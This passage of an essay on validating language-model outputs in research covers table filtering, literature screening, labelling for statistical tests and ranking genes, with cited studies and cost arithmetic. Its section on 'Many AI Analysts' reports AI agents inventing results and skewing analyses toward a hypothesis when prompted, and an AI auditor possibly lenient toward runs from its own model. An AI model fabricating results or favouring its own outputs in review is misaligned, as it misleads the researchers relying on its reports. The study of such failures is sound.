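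The ICH guideline is about measuring drugs and the FDA draft excludes drug discovery, so neither covers the biologist's list. But their ideas work well together. The kind of decision determines which properties a laboratory needs, and the stakes determine how much evidence it needs for each. The table applies the first idea to four common decisions.

| Decision | Indispensable | Can be traded |
|---|---|---|
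| Filtering a supplied table | Correctness and output validity | Low prompt sensitivity, if the prompt never changes |
| Screening studies for a review | Recall | Precision and stability |
| Labelling data for a statistical test | Correctness on a checked sample, and low prompt sensitivity | Perfect labels, if the errors can be estimated |
| Ranking candidates or drawing a conclusion without an answer key | Low prompt sensitivity, output validity and later confirmation | Identical runs |

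### Filtering a supplied table

Suppose the biologist wants every gene with an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and up to 0.10. There is only one right answer, and one missing or invented gene makes the list wrong. Correctness and output validity are therefore essential, and if the list is correct on every run, it is also stable.

A language model is a poor tool for this job, because one line of Python does it exactly:

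`table[(table.padj > 0.05) & (table.padj <= 0.10)]`

The line can return only rows that are in the table, and it returns the same rows every time. The biologist would have to run it anyway to check a model's list, and would then no longer need that list.

A model can still help by writing the code. The biologist then has to check the code only once, using two small tables with known answers. One should include genes at exactly 0.05 and 0.10, and the other should have no qualifying genes. The biologist should also test missing values, because DESeq2 leaves the adjusted p-value blank for some genes. In R, the language DESeq2 runs in, a simple filter on an ordinary table returns an empty extra row for every blank.

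The prompt has to state the rule completely. When Cui and Alexander left details of data preparation unspecified, models filled them in differently from run to run. Some rules are hard to write as code, such as "keep the genes whose description suggests a role in immunity". Applying that rule takes judgement, so the task is closer to screening or labelling.

### Screening studies for a review

A systematic review gathers all the studies relevant to a question. A database search may return thousands of papers, and reviewers read the titles and abstracts to discard the irrelevant ones. If they keep an irrelevant paper, someone spends a few minutes on it later, but a relevant paper they discard is usually never recovered, so recall matters most.

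*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 515 screening prompts on three open models and four published medical reviews, once with titles and once with abstracts, for a total of 12,360 runs. All four reviews were published after the models' training data ended. The prompts differed in length, in which part of a paper they emphasised, and in how much information about the review they included.

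Mean recall was 83.6%, and mean specificity, the share of irrelevant papers that the model discards, was 36.6%. One of the published averages must be slightly off, because Adam and colleagues define accuracy as the mean of recall and specificity, and their accuracy of 61.1% would require a specificity of 38.6%.

The table shows what such rates would mean for a search that returns 1,000 papers, 50 of them relevant. The last two rows use results from other studies that Adam and colleagues cite. Those studies screened different papers, so the comparison is rough.

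| Screener | Recall | Specificity | Relevant papers lost | Irrelevant papers left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs | 83.6% | 36.6% | 8 | 602 |
| Prompts with the best F1 score | 72.2% | 66.1% | 14 | 322 |
| Prompt with the best recall | 98.8% | 8.7% | 1 | 867 |
| One human reviewer | 86.6% | 79.2% | 7 | 198 |
| GPT-4 with optimised prompts | 97.7% | 85.2% | 1 | 141 |

Recall is indispensable but can't be the only measure, because a program that keeps every paper has a recall of 100%. The prompt with the best recall came close to keeping them all. Apart from the required answer format, it read only "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and did not mention screening. For a filter that discards papers at random, recall and specificity add up to about 100%, whatever share it keeps. The sum is 107.5% for the best-recall prompt, 120% for the average run and 166% for the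 single human reviewer.

Adam and colleagues note that the models matched human recall on abstracts, at 86.6%. But the models' specificity was only 30.9%, so they achieved that recall by keeping most of the irrelevant papers.

A prompt that includes the review's selection criteria asks for something more specific than one that doesn't, so the models should answer differently. The large differences between these prompts therefore don't measure prompt sensitivity. Including the criteria raised the F1 score by 8 percentage points and lowered recall by nearly 5. The criteria presumably served mainly as reasons to exclude papers. A team that picks its prompt by F1 score will therefore tend to choose one that misses relevant studies.

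The savings also depend on whether prompts are chosen for F1 or recall. For a typical review that takes 67 weeks and costs $141,000, Adam and colleagues estimate that the best-F1 prompts would save 8 to 9 weeks and about $18,000, while the best-recall prompts would save about one week and $2,300. The paper's abstract reports a 34.5% to 37.5% reduction in screening work for the best-F1 prompts, but the paper's own formula gives 62% to 66%. The best-F1 prompts would also miss more than a quarter of the relevant studies.

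The tested models are old, and the GPT-4 result suggests that a better model with a better prompt can avoid most of this trade-off. The reference seems to consist of the papers each review finally included. If so, a model is marked wrong for keeping a paper that a careful human would also have kept for a full reading and rejected later, which understates the model's specificity.

Stability matters much less in screening. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) had 12 models screen papers for two software engineering reviews, five times each at a temperature of 0. On one review, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model had exactly the same accuracy in all five runs, but each got only 77 of 126 papers right (61.1%). A model could get that score by giving every paper the same label. The language models also had no consistent advantage over older text classifiers trained on 50 labelled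 papers.

Disagreement between screeners can be useful here, because a team can choose to discard a paper only if every screener rejects it. If two people each miss 13.4% of the relevant papers and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1.8%, for a joint recall of 98.2%. In the human study, pairs of reviewers reached 97.5%, so their mistakes were nearly independent. Two runs of one model would gain much less, since they tend to miss the same papers. A different model or a substantially different prompt makes a better second screener. If a model returns no usable answer for a paper, the software should keep the paper.

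Recall is hard to verify on a new review because relevant papers are rare. With the best-F1 prompts, the model would discard 642 of the 1,000 papers. If the team checked 100 of these at random and found nothing relevant, there could still be 17 relevant papers among the rest. Testing the model first on a similar, finished review is more efficient because the team already knows which papers belong in it.

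### Labelling data for a statistical test

Researchers often need labels for thousands of texts before they can test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Errors in these labels matter mainly if they change the result of the test.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often replacing human labels with model labels changes a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and collected 13 million labels from 18 models with various prompts. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted an error whenever the conclusions differed.

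The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the most capable models and 50% with the smallest. The error rate varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology in some set-ups. Models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. Even when they detected a real effect, their estimate of its size was often very inaccurate.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with model labels, the result counts as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence is almost the same. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05, and a second team of human annotators would presumably also have reversed many of those results. The tested models are also no longer the best available.

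But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the cutoff. Suppose a share π of the texts in a group really has some feature. The model finds it in a share r of those texts (its recall) and wrongly reports it in a share f of the others. The share it reports is

observed share = π × r + (1 − π) × f

If r and f are the same in both groups, the observed difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by (r − f). With r = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a true difference of 10 percentage points is observed as 6 and may go undetected in a statistical test. This fits the finding that missed effects were the most common error.

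Error rates that differ between groups are worse than equal ones because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 30% of the texts in both groups have the feature and the model's recall is 90% in both, but the false positive rate f is 5% in group A and 15% in group B. With 1,000 texts per group, the model classifies 90% of all texts correctly, yet it reports the feature in 30.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B. This false difference has a p-value of about 0.001. Adding more texts makes it look more certain, and a perfectly stable model would reproduce it every time.

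A laboratory therefore needs people to label a random sample from each group, so that it can measure the model's error rates and correct its results. If people find the feature in 30% of the sample from group B and the model finds it in 37.5%, the analyst subtracts 7.5 percentage points from the model's share for the whole group.

The corrected estimate is still uncertain. With a sample of 200 human-labelled texts from group B, its standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 if the analyst used only the human labels. It would take about 325 human labels to get the same precision without the model. The model's labels therefore add only as much precision as about 125 more human labels would, even if the model labelled 100,000 texts.

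This arithmetic helps explain a surprising result from Baumann and colleagues, who compared 21 remedies. Using 100 human labels alone protected better against false positives than using 100,000 model labels, partly because a test on 100 texts rarely detects any effect, real or false. The false-positive rate was about 10% with human labels alone and 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher announcing a discovery should accept more missed effects in exchange for fewer false positives, but one looking for leads to test later may not want to.

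Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, compared with 21% for the characteristics of the task and 8% for the model's accuracy on it. Careful wording therefore does little to make conclusions right on average. But a dishonest researcher who chose among the tested models and a handful of paraphrases could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects.

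The two results are compatible because different wordings err on different hypotheses, and none is reliably better or worse than the others. If each of 50 set-ups had an independent 10% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.5%. An honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result also risks reporting a false positive. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and reporting every combination tried. If the conclusion changes between equivalent prompts, the labels are not adequate evidence for it.

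### Ranking candidates or drawing a conclusion without an answer key

When a biologist asks a language model which 20 genes are most worth following up, nobody knows the answer yet, so an expert can't check even a sample of it. The same is true of most questions researchers ask about new data. Correctness still matters most, but only a later experiment can measure it. Until then, the laboratory can check whether the answer depends on choices that shouldn't matter.

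Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested this with AI agents that ran whole analyses on their own. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then cleaned the data, chose a statistical method and decided whether the data supported the hypothesis. One dataset was the football referee data that 29 human teams had analysed. The others came from an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down and from surveys of American voters.

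The researchers used four models and gave each agent one of five personas. One persona had a neutral prompt. In the other four prompts, the researchers described the hypothesis as implausible, described it as plausible, asked the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis within normal practice, or openly encouraged it to search for a significant result.

The agents disagreed widely even when they had the same data and the same target. On the voter surveys, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one.

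That gap mostly reflects responsiveness, since an agent that searches for a significant result because its prompt told it to is following instructions. The sceptical and plausible personas are a better test of prompt sensitivity because the requested analysis was the same and only the expected result differed. The results under those two personas differed modestly. A biologist who mentions a favourite gene in passing therefore probably does limited harm, but a biologist who asks the model to find evidence for that gene can expect the model to report some.

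An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected about a third for faults such as invented results. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the first three personas, and 53% and 57% with the two that sought confirmation. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor rejected fewer of the runs produced by Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself (18%) than of those produced by any other model. Those analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have been lenient towards them.

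A better auditor wouldn't solve the whole problem, because many of the conflicting analyses were defensible. Someone who reads one sound report can't tell that 20 other sound analyses reached the opposite conclusion. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full range of results together with the prompts. They also found that a detailed specification reduces the disagreement: when agents were given the documented method of one of the human teams that had analyzed the football data, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

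Checking the gene list means trying several equivalent prompts and several reasonable ranking rules, such as different ways of weighing effect size against the p-value. If a gene stays near the top under all of them, its high rank doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of prompt or rule. Every listed gene must also appear in the table. The rankings don't have to match exactly, because two genes with nearly equal evidence can swap places without harm.

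Confirmation needs a comparison group. If the biologist follows up only the model's choices and half are real, that doesn't show the model helped, because half of all 127 genes might be real. The biologist could instead follow up 15 of the model's genes and five drawn at random from the rest, without telling the person who runs the experiments which are which. One such round is weak evidence, because even if nine of the 15 and one of the five proved real, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Several rounds with the same model would give a clearer answer.

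### Checks in order of cost

A failed check can make all the later ones unnecessary, so it makes sense to start with the check that takes the least effort. The effort each check takes depends on the field, but the order is usually similar.

| Check | Typical cost | What it can reject | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every item and check the format | Seconds of computing | Invented items and broken output | Permitted but wrong items |
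| Try inputs with known answers, such as an empty or reshuffled table | A few runs | A model that ignores the table or copies its first rows | Errors on harder inputs |
| Repeat the prompt | Cents per question | Answers that came up by chance | Errors that recur in every run |
| Reword the prompt, and change the request once | More runs, and a person to confirm which prompts are equivalent | Answers that depend on phrasing, and a model that ignores the request | Errors that every wording produces |
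| Use a second model or an independent method | More runs, or an analyst's day | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Shared mistakes |
| Have experts check a random sample | Hours to weeks of expert time | Consistently wrong answers | The experts' own mistakes |
| Run a new experiment or wait for the outcome | Months | Findings that the experts also got wrong | Chance results and faults in the experiment |

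The first two checks would have exposed Claude's list in Riasat's experiment for almost nothing, whereas ten repeated runs did not expose it.

A laboratory can stop at the first failure, but passing the easier checks doesn't make the harder ones unnecessary, because agreement alone can't show that an answer is right. How far down the table the laboratory has to go depends on the decision. Code that filters a data table needs only the second check. Screening and labelling need a sample that people have judged, and a new scientific claim needs the last check.

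When a prompt fails a check, people may also be tempted to rewrite it until it passes. A prompt tuned this way may suit only those test cases, so the final check has to use cases that were not used in the tuning. Under the ICH guideline, chemists write down the criteria for success before the validation study begins, and doing the same would help here.

### When a person reviews every output

Expert review makes some properties less important, but only where the reviewer can see the mistake. An expert who reads a list of 20 genes may notice an odd one but won't notice one that the model left out. Review therefore makes lower precision and output validity easier to accept, and makes recall more important.

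In screening, people already read every paper the model keeps, so its false positives only take up their time, but nobody sees the papers it discards. In labelling, checking a label properly means judging the item again, so the model helps only if checking is faster than labelling from scratch. In data analysis, the reviewer needs to see the code and the results of other reasonable methods, because a single report can look sound on its own.

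Reviewers also miss errors and introduce new ones. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of these errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs. The final error rate is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 4.8%, about half the original rate. If the reviewer tends to defer to the model and catches only 20% of the errors, the final rate is 9.8%, almost the same as without review.

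The expert analysts in the study that Zhang and Coston cite showed that deference is common enough to take seriously. The FDA's principles ask for tests of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. A laboratory can run such a test by slipping outputs with known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer finds. Asking the reviewer to answer before seeing the model's answer would reduce deference, but it would also remove most of the time saved.

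### Whether testing costs more than the task saves

Full testing can cost more than the model saves. Adam and colleagues estimate that the prompts with the highest recall save about $2,300 per review. If experts charge $3,000 to check a sample of the discarded papers, the team would spend less by screening by hand.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports using the model untested only if mistakes have minor consequences. If mistakes have serious consequences and testing costs more than the model saves, the laboratory shouldn't use the model for that task. A team that does ten reviews can also spread the $3,000 over all of them, but only if the reviews are similar, and Adam and colleagues found large differences between their four reviews.

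A check is worth paying for if the chance that it reveals a serious problem, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, is greater than its cost. Suppose following up 20 genes costs $2,000 each, or $40,000 in total. A $1,000 check is then worth paying for if there is more than a 2.5% chance that it would stop the laboratory from following up a worthless list. If the biologist only wants ideas to discuss with colleagues, a worthless list wastes a few minutes, and looking up the gene names is enough.

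The loss also depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. A team that keeps the discarded papers on file can screen them again when a better model appears. A published false finding is much harder to undo once other laboratories have built on it, and so is a treatment that has harmed a patient. Decisions that are this hard to undo justify the expensive checks even when an error is unlikely.

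Testing also has to be repeated. The ICH guideline calls for partial or full revalidation when a procedure changes, and a new model version is such a change. A laboratory can reduce the work by saving a set of inputs with verified answers and rerunning the model on them after each update.

Making a decision reversible sometimes costs less than testing the model thoroughly. The biologist could follow up five of the 20 genes first. If ten of the 20 were real and the biologist picked the five at random, the chance of all five failing would be about 1.6%. If all five fail, the biologist can abandon the list with $30,000 of the $40,000 unspent.
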